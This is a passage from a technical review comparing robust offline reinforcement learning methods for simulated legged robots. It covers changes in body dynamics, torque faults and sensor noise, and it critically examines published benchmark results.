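An uncertainty set helps only if it includes the changes the robot will meet, which depends on how the method measures the distance between environments. RFQI uses total variation. DR-SAC uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which depends on how much more or less likely each outcome becomes. DROCO, a method from 2025, uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which depends on how far the next state moves.

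The table applies each definition to a simulated hopper in which s′ is the only possible next state.

| Method | The opponent's most harmful choice | Value used for the next state | Does the set contain a heavier torso? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQI | send the robot to the fail state with probability ρ | (1 − ρ)V(s′) | no |
| DR-SAC | none available | V(s′) | no |
| DROCO, in theory | move the next state by up to ε | the lowest V within ε of s′ | yes, if no next state moves by more than ε |

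A heavier torso moves the hopper's next state slightly but with certainty. All the probability moves to the new state, so the total variation distance is 1 even if the two states differ by a millimetre, and RFQI with ρ = 0.5 does not cover the change. The KL divergence is infinite because the new state had no probability before. In that case, DR-SAC's exact update is the same as an update without an opponent. In practice, Cui and colleagues train a generative model whose next-state predictions vary. Any protection for the hopper must come from that variation, which reflects how the model was fitted as well as how the robot behaves.

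The Wasserstein distance suits changes in mass better because a small shift in the next state produces only a small distance. But its set, like the other two, allows the opponent a separate choice at every state and action. The opponent can therefore make the torso heavy during the push-off and light during the landing, although a real robot's mass would not change between the two. Training against such changes can make a policy more cautious than a fixed change in mass requires.

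RAMBO, another 2022 method by Rigter and colleagues, alternates between improving the policy in a learned model of the robot and making adversarial changes to that model to lower the policy's return. A second objective keeps the model accurate on the recorded transitions. The adversarial changes can therefore lower the return most where data are scarce, while at well-recorded states the model must still match data from the robot with its original mass. Like 1R2R, RAMBO protects mainly against policy-induced shift.

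### Adding recordings from a damaged robot

*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DROCO, a method that trains a policy on two sets of recordings. A small *target* dataset comes from the robot that the policy will control, and a large *source* dataset comes from a robot with a different body. An engineer might have this combination after recording a few runs on a real machine and many in an imperfect simulator. DROCO is meant to use the source data without learning physics that is wrong for the target robot, and to cope if the target robot changes later.

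They used HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and a four-legged ant. The target data were a random 10% of each robot's medium, medium-replay, medium-expert and expert datasets from D4RL, which made 16 datasets. For the source data, they altered each robot, trained a new SAC policy on it and recorded about a million transitions. One kind of alteration restricted the joints. For example, HalfCheetah's back thigh kept only 1% of its normal range, which practically locked it. The other kind changed the body shape, such as the size of the hopper's torso or the length of the ant's front legs.

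In a preliminary test, Qiao and colleagues trained an existing method, IGDF, on expert hopper data from both robots, then restricted the joints of the target robot. With the full target dataset, IGDF lost 40.9% of its score at the medium level of restriction and 72.4% at the hard level. When they kept only a tenth of the target data, the losses grew at every level. Under a mild change in body shape, the loss rose from 21.8% to 66.9%. They conclude that a policy trained on little data overfits the physics in the dataset. A smaller dataset also contains fewer stumbles and recoveries, which could also explain the larger losses.

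#### How DROCO values the next state

For target data, DROCO uses the ordinary target r + γV(s′). For source data, it first trains seven models on the target recordings. Each predicts where the target robot would have ended up after the same state and action. DROCO then uses

r + γ [V(s′) − β (V(s′) − m)]

where s′ is the recorded next state of the altered robot and m is the lowest value among the seven predicted states. If V(s′) is 200 and m is 150, the next state counts as 150 when β = 1 and as 195 when β = 0.1. DROCO also limits the influence of very large errors on the source data by using the *Huber loss*, which grows in proportion to a large error instead of to its square.

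The theory behind DROCO covers an idealised version of the method, which uses the lowest value within a distance ε of each next state recorded on the source robot. If the target robot's next state lies a distance d from the source robot's, this leaves a margin of ε − d. In a deterministic environment, a later change that moves the target robot's next state by no more than this margin cannot push the policy's value below the learned estimate. With ε = 0.10 and d = 0.07, the margin is 0.03. A larger ε gives more protection but makes the policy more cautious on the unchanged robot.

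Qiao and colleagues also state the guarantee for random environments, but their proof treats a limit on the average shift in the next state as a limit on every shift. A fault that does nothing half the time and shifts the state by 2ε the other half meets an average limit of ε but exceeds ε whenever it acts. The argument is sound for a heavier torso in a deterministic simulator, because the added mass shifts each next state by a definite amount.

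The working version replaces the region with the seven models' predictions. As with 1R2R, the spread of these predictions mostly reflects a shortage of data rather than how much the robot's body might change.

#### Scores before and after the change

Qiao and colleagues compared DROCO with six methods on the unchanged target robots, training each with five random seeds. IQL and CQL simply learned from the merged data. DARA lowers the rewards of source transitions that look unlike the target robot's, and BOSA leaves out transitions to which its model of the target robot assigns low probability. IGDF and OTDF keep only the source transitions most like the target robot's.

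With joint-restricted source robots, DROCO averaged a normalised score of 69.1 over the 16 datasets, and the next best method, OTDF, averaged 60.6. With changed body shapes, DROCO averaged 72.9 and OTDF 64.1. DROCO had the best score on nine of the 16 datasets in both settings.

The perturbation tests compared DROCO only with IGDF and OTDF. The main results are for HalfCheetah, with expert data and a source robot whose back thigh was locked. The table gives each score with its percentage loss in brackets. All the perturbed scores except DROCO's 54.4 are calculated from the published losses and unperturbed scores.

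| Test environment | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Mild joint restriction | 54.4 (19.3%) | below 39.8 (over 50%) | below 23.8 (over 50%) |
| Mild change in body shape | 39.0 (42.1%) | 29.9 (62.4%) | 10.0 (78.9%) |
| Strongest adversarial change | 41.9 (37.9%) | 21.0 (73.6%) | 7.6 (84.0%) |

OTDF scored 12 points higher than DROCO on the unchanged robot, but DROCO scored higher after every change. Choosing between them by their scores on the unchanged robot would have meant picking the policy that coped worse with a mildly restricted joint. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end when the robot falls, so the losses reflect worse running rather than shorter episodes.

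In the last row, the test replaces each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest Q-value. DROCO trains against low-value next states, so this test is closer to its training than the two body changes are. On Walker2d, an adversarial change of the same strength lowered DROCO's score by 23.4%, from 106.0 to 81.2, while OTDF's score fell by 55.9% and IGDF's by 75.3%.

All of these policies had some preparation for a restricted joint, because their source recordings came from a robot with a locked thigh. Qiao and colleagues say this is why DROCO handled joint restrictions better than changes in body shape, which its data did not include. The explanation is plausible, but the two "mild" changes may not be equally difficult. A cleaner test would train policies on data from each kind of altered robot and compare how much performance they lose under both kinds of change.

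All three methods had the same recordings, but IGDF and OTDF discard the source transitions that differ most from the target robot's, which are likely to include those where the locked thigh mattered. That makes sense if the robot won't change, but it removes examples of how to run with a bad joint. DROCO keeps those examples. In the HalfCheetah test it used β = 0.1, which gave the locked-thigh robot's actual next state nine times the weight of the worst prediction. Much of DROCO's resistance to joint restrictions may therefore come from ordinary learning from a damaged robot's data.

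IQL trained on the merged data also keeps every source transition and has no worst-case term. It scored only 49.7 on the unchanged HalfCheetah, so DROCO's additions clearly helped there. Testing IQL under perturbation would have shown whether those additions also reduced the losses when the environment changed. Perturbation results for BOSA would have been informative too, because it had the highest unperturbed score on this dataset, 84.3. Like Panaganti and colleagues, Qiao and colleagues judge robustness by average scores and do not report a tail return.

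### What a flat curve can mean

A score that stays level as body mass changes is little evidence of robustness if it started near zero. In Wang and colleagues' table, two methods, SAC-N and EDAC, score 0 on all six datasets for AntMaze, a task in which a four-legged ant earns a reward only for reaching a goal in a maze. If the ant were made heavier, both scores would probably stay at zero, leaving no degradation to measure. EDAC also has the highest average in the table on the ordinary running and hopping tasks, at 92.9, so a method's good results elsewhere don't rule out this problem.

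A line can also stay level well above zero because the score is too coarse. Suppose an ant normally reaches the goal in 400 steps and has 700 available. A heavier body could increase the time to 600 steps without changing the success rate, but the average time to the goal would show the loss. Changes in friction can also produce a level line, because a gait that needs little grip is unaffected until the floor becomes slippery enough for the foot to slide. The experimenter then has to extend the range of friction values until at least one policy fails, or the test cannot show which policy is more robust.

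Wang and colleagues' own method, GEM, is a useful case for thinking about mass because it changes how a trained policy chooses its actions. At each step, it generates up to 1,024 candidate actions by default, plus one fixed proposal, and picks the one with the highest total of

average Q − λ × (disagreement among critics) + w × (support in the data)

The support term measures how likely the behaviour policy was to take each candidate, relative to the other candidates in the same state. Engineers can adjust λ, w and the number of candidates without retraining. With unchanged D4RL robots, GEM averaged 89.7 on the running and hopping tasks, while IQL, which is trained in largely the same way, averaged 81.6. On AntMaze, GEM averaged 66.3 and IQL 57.2. GEM's scores are means over only three seeds.

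On a heavier robot, GEM has the same weakness as other conservative methods. Its terms all describe the original body, so they can penalize the stronger push the robot now needs. An engineer could try smaller values of w on the heavier robot and keep the best one, but the resulting curve would not be comparable with that of a policy whose settings stayed fixed.

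## Faulty actuators and noisy sensors

A heavier body moves differently under the same torque. A weak motor produces less torque than the policy commands, and a faulty sensor gives the policy inaccurate information. Motor and sensor faults can both make a robot fall, but researchers have developed different remedies for them.

### How each error passes through the loop

If the hopper's thigh motor delivers only 70% of the torque the policy commands, a large command loses more torque than a small one, so the fault does the most harm during hard pushes. At the next step, the policy receives an accurate reading of the resulting posture and can respond, but the motor also delivers only 70% of the torque in that response.

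When a sensor is wrong, the motors work properly but the policy responds to a posture the robot isn't in. The harm depends on how steeply the command changes with the reading. If the thigh command rises by 5 for every radian of torso tilt, an error of 0.05 radians shifts the command by 0.25, compared with 0.05 if the slope is 1. A sensor that always reads 0.05 radians too high can make the policy hold the torso at the wrong angle, and the mistake can't be detected from that sensor alone.

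A policy can limit the harm from sensor errors by reacting less strongly to changes in the readings, or by checking each reading against the robot's recent motion, but neither method can make up for torque that a faulty actuator fails to produce.

### Torque faults on three robots

Ayabe and colleagues compared BCQ, TD3+BC and IQL, trained on D4RL's expert data, with PPO, SAC and TD3, trained online. Each joint's torque error stayed constant throughout an episode and was limited to 30% of the commanded torque on Hopper and HalfCheetah and 50% on Ant. The search for adversarial faults ran for 30 generations, with 45 to 120 candidate faults in each.

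Each cell gives the average return over 1,000 episodes without faults, with random faults and with adversarial faults, in that order.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ (offline) | 2,371 / 1,556 / 282 | 11,414 / 8,036 / 244 | 4,511 / 3,102 / −1,129 |
| TD3+BC (offline) | 3,597 / 2,027 / 424 | 11,713 / 9,034 / 1,227 | 4,715 / 3,317 / −1,209 |
| IQL (offline) | 1,631 / 1,290 / 421 | 9,316 / 6,198 / 313 | 4,175 / 2,851 / −1,503 |
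| PPO (online) | 2,529 / 1,456 / 346 | 6,822 / 6,579 / 5,985 | 5,698 / 4,975 / 2,654 |
| SAC (online) | 3,148 / 1,945 / 445 | 7,664 / 5,610 / 2,841 | 6,070 / 4,226 / 942 |
| TD3 (online) | 3,439 / 2,706 / 487 | 7,076 / 5,801 / 3,713 | 5,154 / 3,349 / 685 |

Ayabe and colleagues write that under random faults the offline policies performed about as well as the online ones on Hopper, and comparably or better on HalfCheetah and Ant. Their figures clearly support this only for HalfCheetah, where the offline methods averaged 7,756 and the online methods averaged 5,997. The offline average was 20% lower than the online average on Hopper and 26% lower on Ant.

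Under random faults, the offline policies lost a larger percentage of their return than the online policies on every robot. The offline policies lost 36% on Hopper, 28% on HalfCheetah and 31% on Ant, while the online policies lost 33%, 17% and 26%. The offline policies still had the higher return on HalfCheetah because they started with a much higher one.

Under adversarial faults, the gap between the offline and online policies was much wider on two of the robots. On HalfCheetah, the offline policies lost 94% of their return and the online policies lost 42%. On Ant, the online policies averaged 1,427, while the offline average fell to −1,280, far below what the robot would earn by standing still. It gets 1 point per step for staying up and loses points for torque and contact forces, so standing still for a full episode would earn nearly 1,000. With faults limited to 0.3, the offline policies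 still averaged 1,689, so their negative average depends on the higher limit. On Hopper, the two groups lost nearly the same share of their return, 85% and 86%.

Returns also varied widely under random faults. The standard deviation of TD3+BC's returns on Hopper was 93 without faults and 1,394 with random ones. In a rough model, each random fault either does nothing or does as much damage as the adversarial fault. About half of the random faults would then have to be damaging, and the standard deviation would be about 1,590, not far from the measured value. The worst tenth of episodes with random faults would be as bad as the adversarial result. On this robot, serious damage doesn't seem to require a rare combination of torque errors.

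### Is the offline setting the cause?

Ayabe and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability comes mainly from the offline setting itself, because it appears in all three offline methods, whether the policy is deterministic or chooses its actions partly at random. But their results from training the same methods on other D4RL datasets weaken this conclusion.

| Data and method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
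|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert, BCQ | 2,928 / 1,581 / 453 | 10,566 / 7,139 / 1,135 | 4,250 / 3,397 / 1,467 |
| Medium-expert, TD3+BC | 3,059 / 1,706 / 500 | 11,729 / 9,494 / 2,273 | 4,588 / 3,818 / 1,837 |
| Medium-expert, IQL | 879 / 790 / 432 | 6,974 / 5,683 / 2,044 | 4,131 / 3,235 / 1,074 |
| Medium, BCQ | 2,030 / 1,483 / 609 | 5,504 / 5,077 / 3,462 | 4,219 / 3,361 / 2,597 |
| Medium, TD3+BC | 1,969 / 1,569 / 741 | 5,739 / 5,329 / 3,568 | 4,194 / 3,433 / 1,206 |
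| Medium, IQL | 1,200 / 1,116 / 598 | 5,364 / 4,903 / 2,814 | 3,527 / 2,946 / 1,329 |

With medium data, the offline methods averaged 649 on Hopper and 1,711 on Ant under adversarial faults, more than the online averages of 426 and 1,427. On HalfCheetah they averaged 3,281, below the online average of 4,180 but above SAC's 2,841. These policies had no more access to a robot than the expert-trained ones, so learning offline can't cause the collapse on its own.

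Ayabe and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to how well they cover states and actions. When they sorted the recorded states and actions into 100 clusters, medium data was spread more evenly than expert data on HalfCheetah and Ant, but not on Hopper. Medium data also brought the largest gains on HalfCheetah and Ant. The strongest support comes from Ant, where combining expert and medium data raised the average return under adversarial faults from −1,280 to 1,459 and lowered the nominal return by only 3%.

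Coverage doesn't explain everything, though. The medium-expert dataset contains all the medium data, yet policies trained on medium data alone did better on average under adversarial faults on all three robots. (For Hopper, the paper gives the medium-expert average as 700, but its three individual results average 462. It also gives 1,262 under random faults, where the individual results average 1,359.)

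The gait a policy learns from its data may also matter. On HalfCheetah, the medium-trained policies had about half the nominal return of the expert-trained ones and kept 59% of that lower return under adversarial faults. The online policies kept 58% of theirs, and they too ran more slowly than the expert-trained policies. A mistimed push probably disrupts a fast gait more than a slow one. Differences in running speed may therefore explain part of the gap between offline and online training on HalfCheetah.

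A fairer comparison would start by testing the SAC policy that recorded the expert data. That policy learned online and runs with the gait the offline methods copied. If adversarial faults also cause a severe drop in its performance, the gait is the more likely cause of the loss, but if its performance holds up, the loss comes from some part of learning from its recordings.

Another useful test would be to train an offline learner on the complete training log of an online learner, including its early failures, and then compare versions of the two with similar nominal returns. Both tests would need several training runs per method. The networks should also be the same size, since PPO's had two layers of 64 units and most of the others had two layers of 256.

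### Altering the recorded actions

Ayabe and colleagues also tried to prepare offline policies for faults by adding them to the expert recordings. They multiplied the recorded actions by random or adversarial factors but kept the original rewards and next states. The random version made little difference on Hopper. On Ant, it raised the average under adversarial faults with a limit of 0.3 from 1,689 to 2,036, but on HalfCheetah it lowered the average without faults from 10,814 to 8,687. Policies trained on the adversarial version performed poorly even without faults, averaging 454 on Hopper, 857 on HalfCheetah and 1,069 on Ant.

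They explain that the altered recordings lack the outcomes of the altered actions. The alteration also shifts the commands in the wrong direction. If the fault reduces a motor to 70%, the altered dataset replaces a recorded command of 0.6 with 0.42 but pairs it with the motion that 0.6 produced. A policy that copies 0.42 reproduces the fault on a healthy robot, and on the faulty robot the joint receives only 0.29. The results fit this account. On all three robots, policies trained on the adversarial version did better with random faults than with none, as a random fault sometimes reverses part of the error.

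To imitate a robot that has adapted to the weak motor, the dataset should instead raise the command to about 0.86. That works only for recorded torques up to 0.7, since commands cannot exceed 1. It also requires knowing the fault, and an engineer who knew it could just scale up the commands. A fault that nobody has identified is harder to handle.

### Fine-tuning under faults

Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, trained policies with faults after offline training. They argue that a policy cannot generally learn from clean data to compensate for faults if doing so requires commands outside the range that its conservative constraint allows. They trained a policy with TD3+BC on expert data, removed the term that keeps it close to the recordings, and continued training online with TD3 for a million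 steps. Before this fine-tuning, they searched for faults that harmed the offline policy. During it, they applied these faults in half of the episodes on Hopper and a tenth on HalfCheetah and Ant.

The table gives normalised scores without faults, with random faults and with adversarial faults, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline only | 111.1 / 62.9 / 13.7 | 96.6 / 75.0 / 12.1 | 119.9 / 86.6 / −21.0 |
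| Online from scratch, adversarial faults | 80.9 / 77.2 / 57.0 | 34.2 / 30.5 / 27.6 | 34.4 / 31.8 / 24.0 |
| Fine-tuned, no faults | 88.5 / 78.5 / 16.7 | 92.7 / 73.4 / 41.0 | 127.7 / 103.4 / 32.9 |
| Fine-tuned, random faults | 102.5 / 95.8 / 57.4 | 93.7 / 82.7 / 51.7 | 134.2 / 104.6 / 56.2 |
| Fine-tuned, adversarial faults | 84.3 / 89.3 / 83.5 | 89.7 / 73.8 / 55.3 | 130.0 / 99.6 / 91.6 |

Fine-tuning with adversarial faults raised the score under such faults by 70 points on Hopper, 43 on HalfCheetah and 113 on Ant. It lowered the score without faults by 27 points on Hopper and 7 on HalfCheetah, and raised it by 10 on Ant. Most of Hopper's loss may not be due to the faults, because fine-tuning without them also lowered its score by 23 points. Fine-tuning with random faults lowered Hopper's score by only 9 points and gave the best results under random faults on all three robots, so it looks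 like the better choice for an engineer who expects ordinary wear.

The scores under adversarial faults probably overstate how well the fine-tuned policies handle such faults. According to an appendix, the test faults were generated against the original offline policy, so although they were new, they were not chosen to exploit the fine-tuned policies' weak points. This may also explain why HalfCheetah's score rose from 12.1 to 41.0 after practice without any faults, since an attack designed for the original policy may be less effective against one that moves differently. A new search for faults against each fine-tuned policy would settle the question.

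To limit how much fine-tuning with faults lowers the score without them, Ayabe and colleagues adjusted the share of episodes with faults, raising it when the policy's score improved and lowering it when the score fell. After three million steps, the Hopper policy scored 97.5 without faults and 81.5 with adversarial ones, compared with 76.5 and 79.1 under a schedule that raised the share steadily. But the adaptive schedule's score without faults had been 100.2 after one million steps and 75.0 after two million, so the drop depends heavily on when training stops. The researchers also chose the adaptive schedule's settings by their average score over the three test conditions, which somewhat favours that schedule.

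Fine-tuning a policy on one kind of fault can make it perform worse under another. In a further test, an attacker chose new torque errors at every step to lower the critic's value estimate. The offline Ant policy scored 72.1 under this attack, but 49.6 after adaptive fine-tuning with constant faults. Fine-tuning with errors that changed at every step raised the score to 97.1.

The method also improved scores under adversarial faults on all three robots when it started from IQL and used SAC for the online stage. The drop in nominal score was larger on Hopper, from 107.6 to 73.6. The starting score of 107.6 is surprisingly high, since IQL's return of 1,631 on the same task in the 2024 comparison corresponds to a score of about 51. The choice of training run or settings can therefore matter more than many of the differences between methods.

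A million hopper steps amount to only about 2.2 hours of motion, but a real robot might fall many times while practising with faults chosen to make it fall. The method is more practical with a simulator, but the policy still gets the interaction that offline training is meant to avoid.

### Smoothing the response to sensor errors

*RORL*, a 2022 paper by Yang, Bai and colleagues on robust offline reinforcement learning, uses clean recordings to train a policy whose actions change less when its sensor readings change slightly. For each recorded state s, the algorithm searches for the nearby state ŝ where the policy's choice of action differs most from its choice at s. It then adjusts the policy to make the two choices more alike.

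RORL smooths the Q-values in the same way, but smoothing values can be dangerous. A hopper tilted by 0.19 radians may recover, while one tilted by 0.21 has already ended its episode. If training makes the values of these two states similar, the policy may treat the second as safe. RORL therefore trains ten Q-networks and lowers the value of an action â that the policy would take at a nearby state towards

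Q(ŝ, â) − u(ŝ, â)

where u is the standard deviation of the ten estimates. The deduction is large where the networks disagree, usually because data are scarce. In tests on Walker2d under sensor attacks, removing this deduction did the most harm. Removing the smoothing of the policy also hurt, especially with larger errors, while removing the smoothing of the Q-values mattered least.

RORL's nominal scores with medium data are high, at 66.8 on HalfCheetah, 104.8 on Hopper and 102.4 on Walker2d. But Yang and colleagues used very light smoothing to obtain these scores and generally used stronger smoothing for the tests with sensor errors, so they don't show how much the stronger smoothing reduces performance when the sensors are accurate.

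### Reconstructing the state

*DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) leaves the policy unchanged and cleans its sensor readings with a separate *diffusion model*, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. During training, the model receives recorded states with added noise, together with the preceding states and the last action, and learns to predict the noise. When the robot runs, the model produces 50 estimates of the true state in parallel, and the policy acts on their average. For example, if the torso was upright 8 milliseconds ago and turning slowly, the model can detect that a reading of 0.15 radians is implausible.

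Each estimate becomes part of the history for the next one, so mistakes can build up. Yang and Xu therefore train the model on short sequences in which it must use its own earlier estimates. On Hopper, training on single steps led to growing errors, and sequences longer than six steps brought almost no further benefit.

### Results under random sensor noise

In the 2022 experiments, Yang and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.3 standard deviations to each reading. The errors did little harm to RORL or to two other methods with several Q-networks, so random noise of this size was too mild to show whether smoothing helped.

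In 2024, Yang and Xu found much larger performance losses. They added bell-curve noise with the same standard deviation to every reading, whatever its unit or normal range, so their noise levels aren't comparable with those in the RORL experiments. The table shows normalised scores without noise, with noisy readings, and with noisy readings cleaned by DMBP.

| Robot, data and noise | TD3+BC | RORL |
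|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert, 0.05 | 95.8 / 7.3 / 77.1 | 108.5 / 15.4 / 55.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay, 0.10 | 45.2 / 28.5 / 44.3 | 66.7 / 43.5 / 61.9 |
| Hopper, expert, 0.05 | 108.9 / 32.2 / 79.1 | 110.4 / 56.9 / 64.3 |
| Hopper, medium-replay, 0.10 | 80.9 / 14.4 / 71.9 | 103.1 / 85.9 / 103.2 |
| Walker2d, expert, 0.10 | 110.7 / 72.9 / 109.2 | 104.8 / 95.4 / 97.8 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay, 0.10 | 84.7 / 40.7 / 84.4 | 88.7 / 88.6 / 88.4 |

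RORL lost a smaller share of its score than TD3+BC in every row, although both nearly collapsed on HalfCheetah with expert data. DMBP recovered most of TD3+BC's loss in all six rows. It added little to RORL on Walker2d, where RORL had lost little.

Broader data did not consistently help against sensor noise. At a noise level of 0.10, TD3+BC on HalfCheetah kept 5% of its score with expert data and 63% with medium-replay data, but on Walker2d it kept 66% with expert data and 48% with medium-replay data.

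Yang and Xu also simulated dead sensors by setting one to five readings to zero. The diffusion model then filled in the missing values, using the working sensors' readings as a guide. With medium-replay data, CQL and RORL lost little performance after this repair.

### Results under sensor attacks

Errors chosen by an attacker do more damage than random errors within the same limit. TD3+BC scored 106.1 on Walker2d with expert data when Yang and Xu drew errors uniformly between −0.10 and 0.10. When they instead drew 20 possible errors at each step and used the one that changed the policy's action most, the score fell to 19.9. Adding DMBP raised it to 69.7. Under the same attack on Hopper with medium-replay data, RORL scored 51.6 alone and 97.5 with DMBP.

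Another attack chose the error that led to the lowest Q-value. On the same Hopper data, RORL scored 98.3 under this attack but 80.7 under uniform random noise. The attack's strength depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates, so a policy that withstands it may still be vulnerable.

Choosing the worst of 20 random errors is also a weak search when the robot has 11 or 17 readings. Yang and colleagues tested a stronger attack that improves its initial guesses by following the gradient of the policy or critic. This attack did more damage than random search, though RORL still outperformed the two other methods. The DMBP results come from the weaker search, so they are weaker evidence of how DMBP would handle an attacker who can exploit the diffusion model itself.

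DMBP also depends on the robot moving as it did in the training data. If a motor weakens, the model still receives the commanded action rather than the smaller torque that reached the joint, so it predicts the motion of a healthy robot. It could then treat an accurate reading of a sagging torso as sensor noise and "correct" it, removing the evidence that the policy should command more torque.

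## Offline and online methods compared on one set of perturbations

The studies of torque faults and sensor noise each tested a few methods under different perturbations, so their results are hard to compare. Chen and colleagues tested 12 offline and 8 online methods with the same procedure. Fourteen of the 20 are *robust* methods, designed to withstand some kind of change, and the other six are standard. The robust methods scored higher on average than the standard ones at every level of severity. But the robust offline methods showed smaller gains over the standard learners they were built from than the robust online methods did, and the reason is still unclear.

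### Twenty methods on two sets of tasks

| Group | Methods | Preparation for change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, standard | IQL, TD3+BC, MOPO, SynthER | none |
| Offline, changed objective | RFQI, RORL, ATLA-IQL | worst-case values, smoothing, or false readings |
| Offline, changed data | RSC-IQL, RAMBO | rewritten recordings or adversarial simulated ones |
| Offline, generative | ROMB, FWM, PLR-PVL | futures generated by learned models of the robot |
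| Online, standard | SAC, PPO | none |
| Online, changed objective | ATLA, ATLA-SA, RSC-SAC | false readings or rewritten experience |
| Online, changed environment | RARL-PPO, RARL-TRPO, DR-SAC | harmful forces or varied physics |

ATLA alternates between training the policy and training a second network, which chooses small errors in the sensor readings to lower the policy's return. ATLA-SA also gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps. RARL uses an opponent that applies forces, such as up to 5 newtons on the hopper's foot. DR-SAC uses domain randomisation. For the legged robots, it draws new values for gravity, body shape and motor strength between 0.9 and 1.1 times nominal at the start of each episode.

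The generative methods use only recorded data. FWM learns a model that generates the next few steps from a recorded state and action, and the critic learns from the rewards along those steps. PLR-PVL trains three such models and picks one of their generated futures for each sample. Chen and colleagues describe this future as the worst case, but their formula picks the one with the largest positive error relative to the critic's estimate, which under the usual sign convention means it went better than expected.

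Each group of methods was tested in 110 perturbed settings across six tasks, with five training seeds per method and 20 episodes per policy in each setting. Both groups were tested on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with identical changes to gravity, body shape and motor strength at four levels, from 10% to 40% off nominal. These three tasks account for 72 of each group's 110 settings. The offline methods learned each of the three from about a million transitions of medium-level data.

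The other three tasks differ between the two groups. The offline methods opened a door with a robot hand, landed a spacecraft and crossed an open maze. The online methods reached for a target with an arm, drove a racing car and crossed a U-shaped maze. Even the two mazes aren't comparable. Motor strength ranged from 0.05 to 0.4 times nominal in the offline maze and from 0.6 to 1.4 in the online one, so the mildest motor fault offline was harsher than the worst one online. Every task has equal weight, so these three tasks make up half of each group's score.

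### The lead of robust methods at each level

Scores fell for both robust and standard methods as the changes became more severe. With offline and online methods pooled, the robust methods led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the most severe.

A smaller lead in points doesn't necessarily mean the robust methods became less effective. If the standard methods scored 50 at the mildest level and 25 at the most severe (invented numbers), the robust methods would score 60.3 and 30.1, about a fifth higher in both cases.

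Part of DR-SAC's lead at the mildest level comes from having trained on perturbations of that size. On the legged robots, that level sets each factor to 0.9 or 1.1 times nominal, the two ends of DR-SAC's training range. DR-SAC did not train on the other levels.

The mix of online and offline methods may also affect the robust group's pooled lead. Six of the 14 robust methods are online, compared with two of the six standard ones. If online methods scored 20 points higher just because their tasks were easier, the difference in mix alone would give the robust group a lead of about 2 points, assuming every method counts equally.

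### Gains over the base learner

It is fairer to compare each robust method with the standard learner it extends, on the same tasks. The table shows each robust method's gain over that learner, with its 95% interval, and its lead over the average of all six standard methods.

| Robust group | Gain over base learner | Methods in that gain | Lead over standard average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed objective | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) | 3 | 9.5 |
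| Online, changed environment | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) | 2 | 9.6 |
| Offline, changed objective | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) | 1 | 2.9 |
| Offline, changed data | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) | 1 | 7.6 |
| Offline, generative | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) | 3 | 9.8 |

The generative methods have the largest lead over the standard average, but they score only 2.5 points higher than IQL, which all three extend. Plain IQL must therefore have scored about 7.3 points above the standard average. The eight robust offline methods have an average lead of 6.7 points when each of the three offline rows is weighted by its number of methods, so plain IQL did slightly better on these tasks than the average offline method designed for robustness.

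By the same arithmetic, ATLA-IQL scored about 11 points above the average of the standard methods, although it is trained to handle false sensor readings and most of these tests changed the physics. RFQI and RORL together averaged about 1 point below the standard methods. Chen and colleagues call RORL their strongest robust offline method. If that refers to these scores, RORL beat ATLA-IQL, and RFQI must have been more than 13 points below the standard average, which would be hard to reconcile with its large gains in earlier tests.

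The five offline methods with a matching base learner gained an average of 2.2 points, and the five online methods with one gained 5.9. This gap is fairly uncertain. If the intervals describe normal distributions, the generative methods differ from the online methods with a changed objective by 3.0 points, with a margin of error of about 3.8, and from those with a changed environment by 4.1 points, just above the margin of 3.9. These margins account only for variation between training runs and would be wider if they also accounted for the choice of tasks and methods.

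Longer training may account for some of the online gain. ATLA and ATLA-SA trained for about five million steps, whereas PPO, their base learner, trained for two million. Chen and colleagues kept these step counts because the original ATLA experiments used them. Without a five-million-step PPO run, the comparison can't separate the benefit of practising with false readings from the benefit of the extra steps.

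Four of the five offline methods in the comparison are Chen and colleagues' adaptations. ATLA was an online method, so they trained its adversary to lower the critic's estimate instead of the measured return. They also adapted RSC to recorded data and replaced the main learned models in FWM and PLR-PVL with a different kind of model. A small gain for one of these methods may reflect the adaptation more than the original idea. RAMBO's result on Walker2d doesn't test adversarial training, because they set its adversarial term to zero there.

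### Does limited coverage keep the offline gains small?

Chen and colleagues suggest that fixed datasets contain little experience of the tested perturbations, and that conservative training may limit the gains further. They did not vary the data to test this possible explanation.

Other experiments show that data coverage affects how well offline-trained policies perform. In Ayabe and colleagues' 2024 tests, adding medium data to expert data greatly improved the four-legged ant's return under adversarial torque faults. Qiao and colleagues found that a hopper policy lost more performance under changed physics when they removed 90% of the target robot's recordings. Coverage matters even when the environment stays the same. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) finds that datasets covering many states can be much more effective than datasets of better but narrower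 behaviour. Its explanation is that policies often fail to generalise to the states they meet at test time.

These results are scores, but the puzzling results from Chen and colleagues are gains over a base learner. Broader data might raise IQL's score as much as FWM's, which would leave the gain at 2.5 points. To support their explanation, an experiment would have to show that the gain grows with coverage.

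A lack of examples with altered gravity or weak motors can't be the whole reason that offline methods gain less, because ATLA, ATLA-SA and RSC-SAC trained only with the original physics and still gained 5.5 points in tests that mostly changed the physics. A more likely reason is that offline data covers a narrower range of states. When false readings make an online robot stumble, it experiences what follows and can learn to recover, but an offline learner given false readings sees only the original recording. ATLA's longer training and ATLA-SA's memory are other possible reasons.

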